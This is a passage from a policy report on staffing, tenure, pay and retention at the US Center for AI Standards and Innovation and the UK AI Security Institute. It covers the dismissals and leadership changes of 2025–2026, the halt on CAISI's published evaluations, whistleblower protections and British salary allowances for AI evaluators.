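The White House opposes the bans, arguing in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) that they would prevent savings and could interfere with the president's constitutional control of the executive branch. Managers need some freedom to move people when work changes, and a permanent ban could protect an office long after its purpose had gone. This objection is weaker for an office whose duties Congress has written into law, because the president cannot lawfully decide that those duties are unnecessary. The administration also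 opposes a section that would create more work for evaluators by requiring the department to measure human involvement in AI-enabled weapons.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212, according to AFGE, the largest union of federal employees. The House also voted 254 to 175 against an amendment that would have cut the department's civilian workforce by more than a quarter. As of mid-November 2026, the House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in the next Congress and the two parties still divided over defence spending.

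## Job security at the US government's AI testing centre

The Pentagon's test office has legal duties that a defence secretary cannot cancel. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has no such protection, because President Biden's administration created it without an act of Congress. The Trump administration has since renamed CAISI twice, pushed out one director after four days and stopped it from publishing its results. CAISI has probably lost few evaluators to outright dismissal, so stronger tenure protection would have prevented only part of the damage.

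### Three names and $10 million a year

The Commerce Department set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It belonged to NIST, and Elizabeth Kelly was its first director. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) describes its task as developing guidelines for safe AI and evaluating the security of new models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help. In November 2024 the centre began chairing a taskforce on AI and national security, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments.

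Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses "Super Intelligence" because it is the president's preferred term for AI.

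The testing continued under each name. Meyer wrote in February 2025 that the institute was "effectively done for", but the Miami Herald reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the centre has six teams, including ones for cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents, and the administration's AI Action Plan gave it 17 tasks.

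CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asked for more funding, reports that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. CAISI's $10 million is about half of one per cent of that amount.

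NIST does not appear to have published a headcount for the centre. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number could be higher if other offices lend staff or pay for some of the work.

### Why a new office is easy to cut

CAISI was 15 months old when the mass dismissals of probationary staff began in February 2025. If it had hired at a steady pace since opening and nobody had left, four-fifths of its staff would have been in their first year, compared with about one in twenty at an old office that replaces 5 per cent of its staff annually. NIST's three-year probationary period could still have covered every scientist CAISI had recruited from outside government.

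An office that relies on short tours always has this problem. If everyone stays for exactly two years, half the staff are in their first year at any time.

Axios reported that month that most of the institute's staff were on probation. It could not tell whether the administration was targeting them for their work or because they were the easiest to dismiss. There were signs of hostility to the work. The administration had left the institute's staff out of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". But NIST's semiconductor offices, which were also new and full of probationers, were on the list for cuts too, even though the administration wanted more American chip factories. This fits better with the institute's staff being targeted because they were easy to dismiss.

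### 497 planned dismissals and 73 actual ones

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. They included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the semiconductor staff. The figure described planned cuts across NIST, although some later commentary treated it as the number of people NIST had decided to dismiss, and even as a count of AI experts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported the same day that some probationary employees had received verbal notice, but officials had not settled how many people to dismiss.

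The Commerce Department dismissed 73 NIST employees on 3 March, about 15 per cent of the planned number. According to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025), all were reportedly on probation, and NIST had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that paid for semiconductor factories and research. Axios (2025) reported that those 42 worked in the semiconductor offices and that the 73 included no technical staff.

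Neither outlet reports how many of those dismissed worked at the AI institute. If Axios is right, at most 31 could have, and none of them were technical evaluators. Axios's claim about technical staff may be too broad, since the hiring power Nextgov describes let NIST recruit scientists and engineers as well as other professionals.

The administration kept most of the probationary employees it had planned to dismiss. As far as anyone has reported, the institute's evaluators kept their jobs because officials chose to spare technical staff, and no law required that choice. Evaluators could not count on officials making the same choice in another round of cuts.

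The threat alone may have done harm. Frazier (2025) argued in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* that AI experts who had considered working for the administration might now think again. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published the institute's application or resignation figures from before and after that February.

The 73 dismissals made up about a tenth of the departures from NIST in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump*, reports that more than 700 people left that year and that the agency shrank by 17 per cent. About 80 of them took the government's offer of several months' pay in return for resigning, and the personnel data show no completed layoffs. Most of the others presumably resigned, retired or reached the end of an appointment, so a rule requiring cause for dismissal would not have kept them. A hiring freeze made them hard to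 replace. In 2025, recruits made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at any science agency Zhang examined. It is unclear how many of the 700 came from the AI institute.

### What the courts did for dismissed probationers

Shortly before the NIST dismissals, a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. The ruling covered the defence and veterans departments and four smaller agencies, but not the Commerce Department. OPM then changed its guidance to say that it was not requiring any dismissals. The National Science Foundation began to take people back, but one dismissed NIST employee complained to reporters that NIST seemed to think the ruling did not apply to it.

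Zhang reports that a court eventually found the mass firings illegal but did not order agencies to reinstate many of the people affected. Some federal employees lost their jobs, returned and lost them again. Others went on paid or unpaid leave after reinstatement and did not resume work for months, in some cases not until December. An evaluator with an offer from an AI company would be unlikely to wait that long. The ruling may deter a future administration from using the same method, but it did little to preserve the offices that had already lost staff.

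### The terms for a new evaluator

The Trump administration's April 2025 order on probation now affects CAISI's job offers. NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff" to evaluate American and foreign AI systems, on an appointment that it can extend to four years without a new competition. The recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period and would then need the written certification that the order introduced, so a manager could end the appointment by not signing. An evaluator who passed the trial and stayed four years would have ordinary tenure protection for at most three of them.

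More senior evaluators also risk being moved into Schedule Policy/Career, a class of posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will. It came into force on 9 March 2026 and covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" (OPM, 2026). Agencies propose posts, OPM reviews the proposals and the president decides by executive order. EPI, a think tank, estimated that about 50,000 employees could be affected. President Trump moved about 8,000 in June 2026, so many more could follow.

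Testing AI models does not determine policy, but CAISI's evaluators also brief officials, assess competition with other countries and help write voluntary standards. An agency could describe some of that as policy work. The June list showed that scientific work does not exempt a post. AERA, an association of education researchers, had warned in *Trump Administration Issues Final Rule on “Schedule Policy/Career” Positions in Federal Government* (2026) that the class could include staff at research agencies.

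NIST advertised its evaluator job in two pay bands. Only the higher band reaches grade 15, and the posts on the June list are mostly at that grade or above. An evaluator who mainly runs cyber tests is therefore unlikely to be moved into the new class, though a team head who briefs the White House plausibly could be. It is unclear whether any of the 8,000 posts are at CAISI.

### The case for easier removal

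The government argues for the new class partly on grounds of competence, because supervisors tell OPM that they have great difficulty removing people for poor work or misconduct. In the rule's summary, OPM adds that agencies need to act quickly against employees who intentionally subvert presidential directives. It also promises that the posts will remain career jobs filled without regard to party. The new class has a democratic rationale too, since voters chose a president who opposed Biden's approach to AI, and officials who quietly continued the old policy would be overriding that choice.

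Frazier considers an AI version of this argument, that removing cautious staff might speed up progress, and replies that NIST carries out policies that other officials set. COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns* (2026) reports that critics of the wider rule fear it will politicise the career workforce. OPM received more than 40,000 public comments, and the Leadership Now Project's *Schedule F Final Rule (Schedule Policy/Career)* reports that 94 per cent opposed the rule. That percentage is weak evidence about the rule's merits, since the people who stood to lose protection had the most reason to comment.

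The government's case is reasonable for officials who draft AI policy but much weaker for those who measure what AI systems do. An agency with at-will power can dismiss an evaluator who refuses to run a test the president has ordered. It can also dismiss one who runs the test properly and reports an embarrassing result, and that evaluator cannot appeal to a board that would demand the reason. Agencies need to remove incompetent evaluators, who may declare a dangerous system safe, but managers can already find most of them during a trial year and dismiss the rest if they document poor performance.

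### Burns, Fall and an acting director

CAISI's best-documented job losses since 2025 have been among its directors. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director on Monday 20 April 2026. The White House forced Burns out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials objected to Burns's time at Anthropic, and some senior White House officials had not known about the appointment. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

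The Commerce Department has not confirmed that motive. One of its officials thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job.

Ordinary tenure protection would not have helped someone in the first week of a job. The episode matters more for recruitment, because few people understand the most advanced models without having worked at one of a handful of companies. If a company's dispute with the president disqualifies its former staff, candidates cannot know whether their own past employer will be next. A former Anthropic employee should not have the final say on Anthropic's models, but CAISI could have had someone else approve those evaluations.

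The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted Fall on new testing agreements with AI companies. Later that month, the department removed the web page about its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

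Fall resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST (2026) announced in July that Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been confirmed as its director. Raman also became acting head of CAISI. He still held both jobs on 8 November, and the department does not appear to have named a permanent CAISI director since.

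One advantage of this arrangement is that a NIST director is confirmed by the Senate and has more standing in Washington than a head of CAISI would. But Raman also has to run the rest of a large laboratory. CAISI has had nobody whose only job is to argue for its budget and defend its findings.

### The halt to published evaluations

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The officials called the halt a pause while the government implemented a new executive order. They worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyber attacks or make biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results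 inside the government.

Under the order, which Trump signed on 2 June, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA were to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, work that resembled CAISI's. The NSA's director would decide when AI developers and researchers could see the results. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

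There is a good case for keeping some results secret, because a detailed account of how well a model finds software flaws could help attackers, but that case does not extend to everything CAISI published. Its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek warned businesses about security weaknesses in products they might soon use. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made this point in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

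It is unclear how complete the halt was at first. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The committee's press release, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), refers to a gap in CAISI's latest output, so either some publication had continued or CAISI had dropped this subject before June. By November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported simply that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

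AP also reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Formally, CAISI still reports to NIST's director. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Others fear political staff could soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry.

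AP did not identify any findings that someone had changed. But an informal arrangement would make such a change hard to detect, because it might not leave a record of who asked for what. The Pentagon's test office has a duty to give Congress unclassified results, so members could at least notice if they were missing. CAISI does not appear to have a similar duty.

The halt on CAISI's publishing may not last. Cairncross was preparing to leave the White House in November, and Trump chose the Pentagon's chief information officer as the acting replacement, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. The administration does not appear to have announced that CAISI may publish again.

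### What protects an evaluator with bad news

Federal whistleblower law forbids managers to punish employees, including those on probation, for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since 2012 it has also covered disclosures about efforts to distort or suppress research and technical information, if this would lead to one of those harms. An employee can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates reprisals, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the agency has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

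How well the law protects an evaluator who reports a suppressed finding depends on the finding. If CAISI discovered that a model gives real help in making a biological weapon, and a manager deleted the result from a report to other agencies, an evaluator who told the department's inspector general would have a strong claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the deleted result showed only that a model was less reliable than its maker advertised, because deleting it might not break any law or endanger anyone.

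Protection is even narrower for classified results. An evaluator can take them to an inspector general and certain other authorised recipients, but has no protection for giving them to a journalist. If the government classifies more of CAISI's work, these limits will apply to more of what its staff find.

Employees in Schedule Policy/Career have a weaker version of these rights. According to OPM (2026), their agencies, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, will enforce the ban on retaliation. OPM has given agencies a model policy for this, but a senior evaluator at CAISI who was in this schedule and reported retaliation would be asking the Commerce Department to investigate its own managers.

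MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is also vice chair of the White House task force on AI. Kupor helps shape AI policy while running the agency that reviews which posts should lose tenure protection. There is no public sign that Kupor has used this position against evaluators, and Kupor said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. But an evaluator with a complaint about AI policy might reasonably want the two roles separated.

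Whistleblower law protects employees only from punishment they can identify. A manager who wants to remove an evaluator can decline to certify the end of a trial year or let a fixed term expire, and cite the budget as the reason. The evaluator would then have to connect that decision to a report written months earlier.

Scientific integrity policies cover some of what the whistleblower statute leaves out. At federal science agencies, they forbid officials to alter or suppress findings for political reasons, and staff can report violations even when no law has been broken. But an agency can rewrite its own policy, and a violation does not by itself give an employee a right of appeal to the board. Trump's May 2025 order on "gold standard science" also put a senior appointee, chosen by the head of each agency, in charge of alleged violations. Such a policy would be most useful if a manager changed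 a number, and would probably do little if the White House openly ordered every report delayed.

### Fast hiring, with no vacancies

CAISI can recruit unusually quickly. NIST has direct-hire authority for evaluators because of a severe shortage of candidates, so it does not have to rank applicants or apply veterans' preference, which one official blamed for delays in the Tech Force. Applicants send a résumé of up to two pages and need a year of relevant specialised experience. Degrees do not count towards the qualifications, which suits a field where many good engineers learned on the job. Recruits must be US citizens, work in person in Washington or San Francisco and disclose their finances every year.

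On 30 September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. CAISI gives no reason on its careers page, but a shortage of money, the hiring freeze or the change of leadership could explain it. If all the evaluators were on four-year appointments with evenly spread start dates and CAISI hired no replacements, it would lose a quarter of them each year, even if nobody resigned or was dismissed.

Even when posts open, pay makes them harder to fill. NIST's pay bands give evaluators more room for raises than ordinary grades. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in summer 2026 that people with the necessary skills could easily earn more at companies. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that this would take more money. Tours are a practical response to a pay gap the government cannot close, but they carry the same risks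 of high turnover and conflicts of interest as the Tech Force.

### What the bills in Congress would change

The House science committee has unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. If each employee cost $250,000 a year and nothing was spent on computing, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400.

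Establishing CAISI in law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing it by administrative order. It would also weaken the argument that the centre is left over from Biden's AI policy, since members of both parties would have voted for it. But it would not secure individual jobs. The Pentagon's test office is also established in law, and it still lost most of its civilian posts.

FedScoop's account of H.R. 9363 covers CAISI's legal status and budget but mentions no minimum staffing, limit on dismissals or duty to publish. A minimum number of filled posts would matter most while no team is hiring. A duty to give Congress unclassified results would make findings harder to suppress, and a fixed term for the director might have prevented Burns's removal. The White House would probably object that a fixed term interferes with the president's control of the executive branch, as it has objected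 to bans on layoffs at the Defense Department.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill on AI standards in February 2026 with two Democrats and another Republican. The bill, *S. 3952* (2026), went to the commerce committee. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but in the meantime CAISI's staff would depend on annual appropriations and on whoever is commerce secretary.

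## Pay, contracts and retention at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI, also depends on the goodwill of ministers, but it has about eight times as much money and offers technical staff up to £145,000 a year. It competes for specialists mainly through pay and unusual work, and puts little emphasis on job security. Senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have joined. The institute does not appear to have published a resignation rate, so it is not known how long most recruits stay.

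### A start-up inside a department

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government launched in June 2023 to build a team of AI researchers inside government. A minister told Parliament that year that it had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. In November the science secretary presented Parliament with *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the new body.

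Ministers founded the institute through a policy paper rather than an act of Parliament, and later ministers have changed it just as easily. Peter Kyle, science secretary in the next government, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its remit. The government's page for the institute now places it in the Cabinet Office, although the institute's website still listed DSIT as its department at the end of November 2026.

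The AI Security Institute's *About* page calls it "a startup in the government", and the description fits its hiring best. According to its *Careers* page, the institute can recruit people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. CAISI can hire only US citizens. The institute's technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, then take coding tests or technical interviews. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads its red team, which tries to break the safeguards on AI models. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report.

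In June 2026 the AI Security Institute had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. When it advertised for a director that year, it reported about 200 staff in total. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October but did not say how many years the money would cover. If spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of 45 per cent.

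The leadership has changed more than the funding. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote the institute's latest public letter to the prime minister, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

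### Base salary and technical allowance

Technical staff receive a base salary plus an allowance they can spend like any other pay. The table compares the AI Security Institute's advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed on 30 August 2026, with IT Jobs Watch's copy of a 2025 advert for a *Software Engineer*.

| Level | Total salary, both years | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
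|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the institute can give an expert a further rise entirely through the allowance, much as American pay bands let a scientist earn more without moving to a new grade.

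The institute pays 28.97 per cent of an employee's base salary into their pension, but contributes nothing on the allowance. For someone at level 7, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, or 15 per cent of total pay.

Base salaries rose by 8 to 12 per cent from one advert to the next, but the allowance fell by the same amount in pounds. A level 5 recruit would have received the same total offer in both years, with about £1,700 more in pension contributions in the second. If the totals stay frozen and prices rise by 3 per cent a year, £145,000 will lose 11 per cent of its value in four years, so the institute's pay advantage can shrink without any minister deciding to end it.

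### What one programme manager would earn

The UK AI Security Institute advertised for a programme manager to plan research for the team that tests what AI models can do in cyber attacks, autonomous work and AI research. Most offers for the job fall between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on the scope of the role and the candidate's experience.

| Item | Annual amount |
|---|---|
| Base salary | £61,620 |
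| Technical allowance | £48,380 |
| Total salary | £110,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution | £17,850 |
| Employer's national insurance, a payroll tax | £15,750 |
| Total cost to the government | £143,600 |

The advert does not name a civil service grade, but the base salary looks like ordinary pay at grade 7, two grades below the senior civil service. If so, a colleague in an ordinary grade 7 job would earn about £61,600 and cost the government about £88,000. Across all grades, the average DSIT employee cost £80,700 in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT staff numbers increase by more than half as GDS moves in* (2025).

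Comparable company pay is harder to find for this job. One rough benchmark is the typical starting salary for graduates of one of the AI Scholars' degrees, which is $150,000, or about £112,000 at the exchange rate in the New York Times report. An experienced programme manager in London would earn about as much as a new graduate of that American course. British technology salaries are usually lower than American ones, which narrows the gap, but AI companies, unlike the institute, can also offer shares.

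The institute does not pay much more than CAISI in cash. Its top salary of £145,000 is worth about $193,000, while NIST's pay bands stop at $197,200. The institute's pay looks generous mainly because the local alternatives pay less. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's publicly funded centre for AI research, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 for someone eligible for high-level security clearance. The AI Security Institute's lowest technical salary is 26 per cent above the top of that range.

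### Contracts, secondments and jobs at AI companies

The programme manager advert does not state whether the job is permanent or fixed-term, and the institute does not appear to have published how many of its staff are on each kind of contract. It also hires consultants and takes people on loan from other employers (secondees), and both groups' benefits may differ from those of direct employees. A secondee who leaves on schedule has not resigned, so a useful retention figure would have to count secondees separately.

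Until the end of 2026, employees in Britain normally need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027, which is shorter than the usual American probationary period. The change matters most to a fast-growing office. If a technical team grows steadily from 30 to 100 in two years and nobody leaves, 70 of its members have less than two years' service, but only about 18 have less than six months. Civil servants also have their department's own disciplinary and appeal procedures.

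Staff who leave for an AI company are subject to the government's general rules on outside jobs. Officials may need permission before accepting one, and senior officials remain covered for two years after they leave. The government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby their former colleagues. The institute does not appear to have published further rules for evaluators who want to join a company whose models they have tested. Such rules would matter more at the institute than in most government offices, because it tests unreleased models and has privileged access to information about how companies develop them.

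Two recent moves to Anthropic by people outside the institute's staff show how awkward such moves can be. Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Clifford, who had drawn up Britain's AI strategy, resigned as chair of Aria, a public research agency, in September 2026 after an MP raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

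A strict waiting period would make evaluators less tempted to be lenient with a future employer. It would also make the institute less attractive to the people it most wants to hire, who often come from AI companies and may expect to return. The institute could instead ask evaluators to declare job applications early and move them off tests of that company's models. This would be a small burden on evaluators but, like the American rule, it would not cover people who expect to apply later.

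### Why other British officials keep changing jobs

In the 2010s, most British departments stopped giving automatic pay rises for experience, so an official who wants more money usually has to be promoted or move to a department that pays better. Someone who stays for five years to master a subject can earn less than a colleague who has changed jobs twice.

Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that high turnover cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is only £90 to £185 for each of the roughly 400,000 civil servants at the time. They describe a larger harm to projects and policies whose managers keep leaving, which is much harder to measure in money.

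The government has a separate pay framework for digital and data specialists that lets departments add an allowance based on assessed skills. An engineer can earn more by becoming better at the same job. *Digital transformation in government* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, showed why departments wanted the framework. Digital specialists made up about 4.5 per cent of the civil service, compared with 8 to 12 per cent of the workforce in industry. These figures are evidence of a shortage, but they do not establish that the allowances reduce resignations.

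The AI Security Institute put its programme manager job outside this framework because it said the work needs deep expertise in AI safety and advanced AI systems. The institute's own allowance reverses the usual incentive to move within government. A level 5 specialist who took an ordinary policy job at the same grade would probably lose about £48,000 a year, which is a strong reason to stay but does nothing to match an offer from an AI company. The loss could also discourage testers from spending a year or two in a department that uses AI, where they might learn which failures matter in practice.

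### Staff numbers without a resignation rate

The AI Security Institute's technical staff grew from 14 researchers in 2023 to "over 30" in an undated description by the institute, and to more than 100 by June 2026. In February 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that there were roughly 200 officials, but this included a whole directorate working on AI policy. Comparing that figure with the institute's present total of about 200 would wrongly suggest that it had not grown. The New York Times figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 probably refers to the technical staff.

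Growth also hides departures. A team that grows steadily from 30 to 100 people in two years has to recruit about 77 people if it loses 5 per cent of its members a year, and about 103 if it loses 25 per cent. Its final headcount would be the same in both cases, but at the higher rate it would have lost about 33 people and would know much less about its own earlier tests.

The public record of departures consists mostly of senior people:

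- Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left to start a nonprofit that will research how to make AI systems behave as intended.
- Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung remained as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.
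- Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy, became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October 2026, as CAIF announced.

The institute also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. None of the three whose new jobs are known went to an AI company, which is mildly encouraging. But organisations announce when leaders leave and rarely when engineers do, and a young engineer may be much more likely than a chief scientist to take an AI company's offer.

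Better pay or stronger tenure would probably not have kept Irving or Leung. Irving moved back to California for family reasons, and the Cabinet Office attributed Leung's decision to personal circumstances. People leaving a job often give polite reasons, but both kept some connection with the institute, which suggests they had not fallen out with it.

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) calls the institute a favourite job to date and invites experienced researchers to apply for the vacancy. Irving had spent a little over two years there, about as long as a Tech Force fellow's tour. That can be long enough for a senior researcher to set up teams and train successors. Such short tenures become a problem if several leaders leave at once, and in 2026 the institute changed its director, chief scientist and chief technology officer.

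Neither parliamentary answer covers resignations, and the National Audit Office does not appear to have audited the institute's pay or retention. Members of Parliament could ask for the figures, but they may have to ask more than once. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request to meet the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

The institute could answer most of these questions by publishing how many technical employees resign each year, their level and length of service, and how many go to AI companies. It could test whether the allowance keeps people by comparing their resignation rate with that of its policy and operations staff, who share the same mission and employer. The comparison would be imperfect because AI companies compete harder for engineers than for policy officials. If engineers still left no more often than their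 colleagues, that would be reasonable evidence that the allowance was helping to retain them.

### Whether pay and purpose can replace protection

A good AI engineer who loses a government job can probably find a better-paid one within weeks, so a salary of £110,000 instead of £62,000 matters far more to them than a right to appeal against dismissal. This is the basic argument for spending on pay before protection, and the institute's recruitment supports it. The institute persuaded people to leave leading AI companies even though it could not promise them shares or a long career.

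The work may have mattered more than the money. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking a first government job. In a later essay, Irving emphasises access to senior officials and the chance to see research affect policy, and admits having underestimated how much useful safety research people could do outside AI companies. Testers also work on models before release. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. CAISI's testers do similar work, but their results now stay inside the government.

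That comparison also weakens the argument for pay. The two governments offer similar top salaries, yet the British institute is larger than CAISI and has kept publishing. Its bigger budget, its freedom to recruit foreigners and the support of successive prime ministers are at least as likely as pay to explain the difference, so CAISI would have to change more than its pay to get the same result.

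If 100 technical employees each receive the level 5 allowance in the worked example, the allowances and the payroll tax on them cost about £5.6 million a year, or 8 per cent of the institute's budget. That is modest for an office whose findings depend on a few scarce skills. But if the rest of government followed, the same allowance for 5,000 specialists would cost about £280 million a year, and many of them would have stayed without it.

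Fairness is a harder objection because it arises between people in the same office. A policy official who explains a test result to the prime minister's staff may have the same base salary as the engineer who ran the test but earn £48,000 less overall. The institute can reply that companies are not competing as hard for the policy official. But it also applies the allowance to programme managers, who by its own description do not need to be machine learning researchers. This is defensible, because they do need to understand the research well enough to challenge it. Still, each extension makes it harder to explain why the next colleague should go without, and loosely defined retention payments spread widely at the American cyber agency CISA.

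Ministers' support has so far been steady. The institute has survived a change of governing party and several reorganisations, and its funding has grown. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited the institute's advice to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026. Irving argues that officials who get results by doing things differently are then given more freedom, which helps them succeed again. This is plausible, although Irving still advises the institute and wants people to join it.

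No minister is publicly known to have tried to suppress the institute's findings or close it, so we don't yet know what would happen if it lost ministers' support. A hostile minister could stop hiring or withdraw the allowance from new contracts, even if staff had tenure protection. A sense of mission would not keep staff for long either, because people who joined to test dangerous models and publish the results would have the most reason to leave once they could no longer do so.
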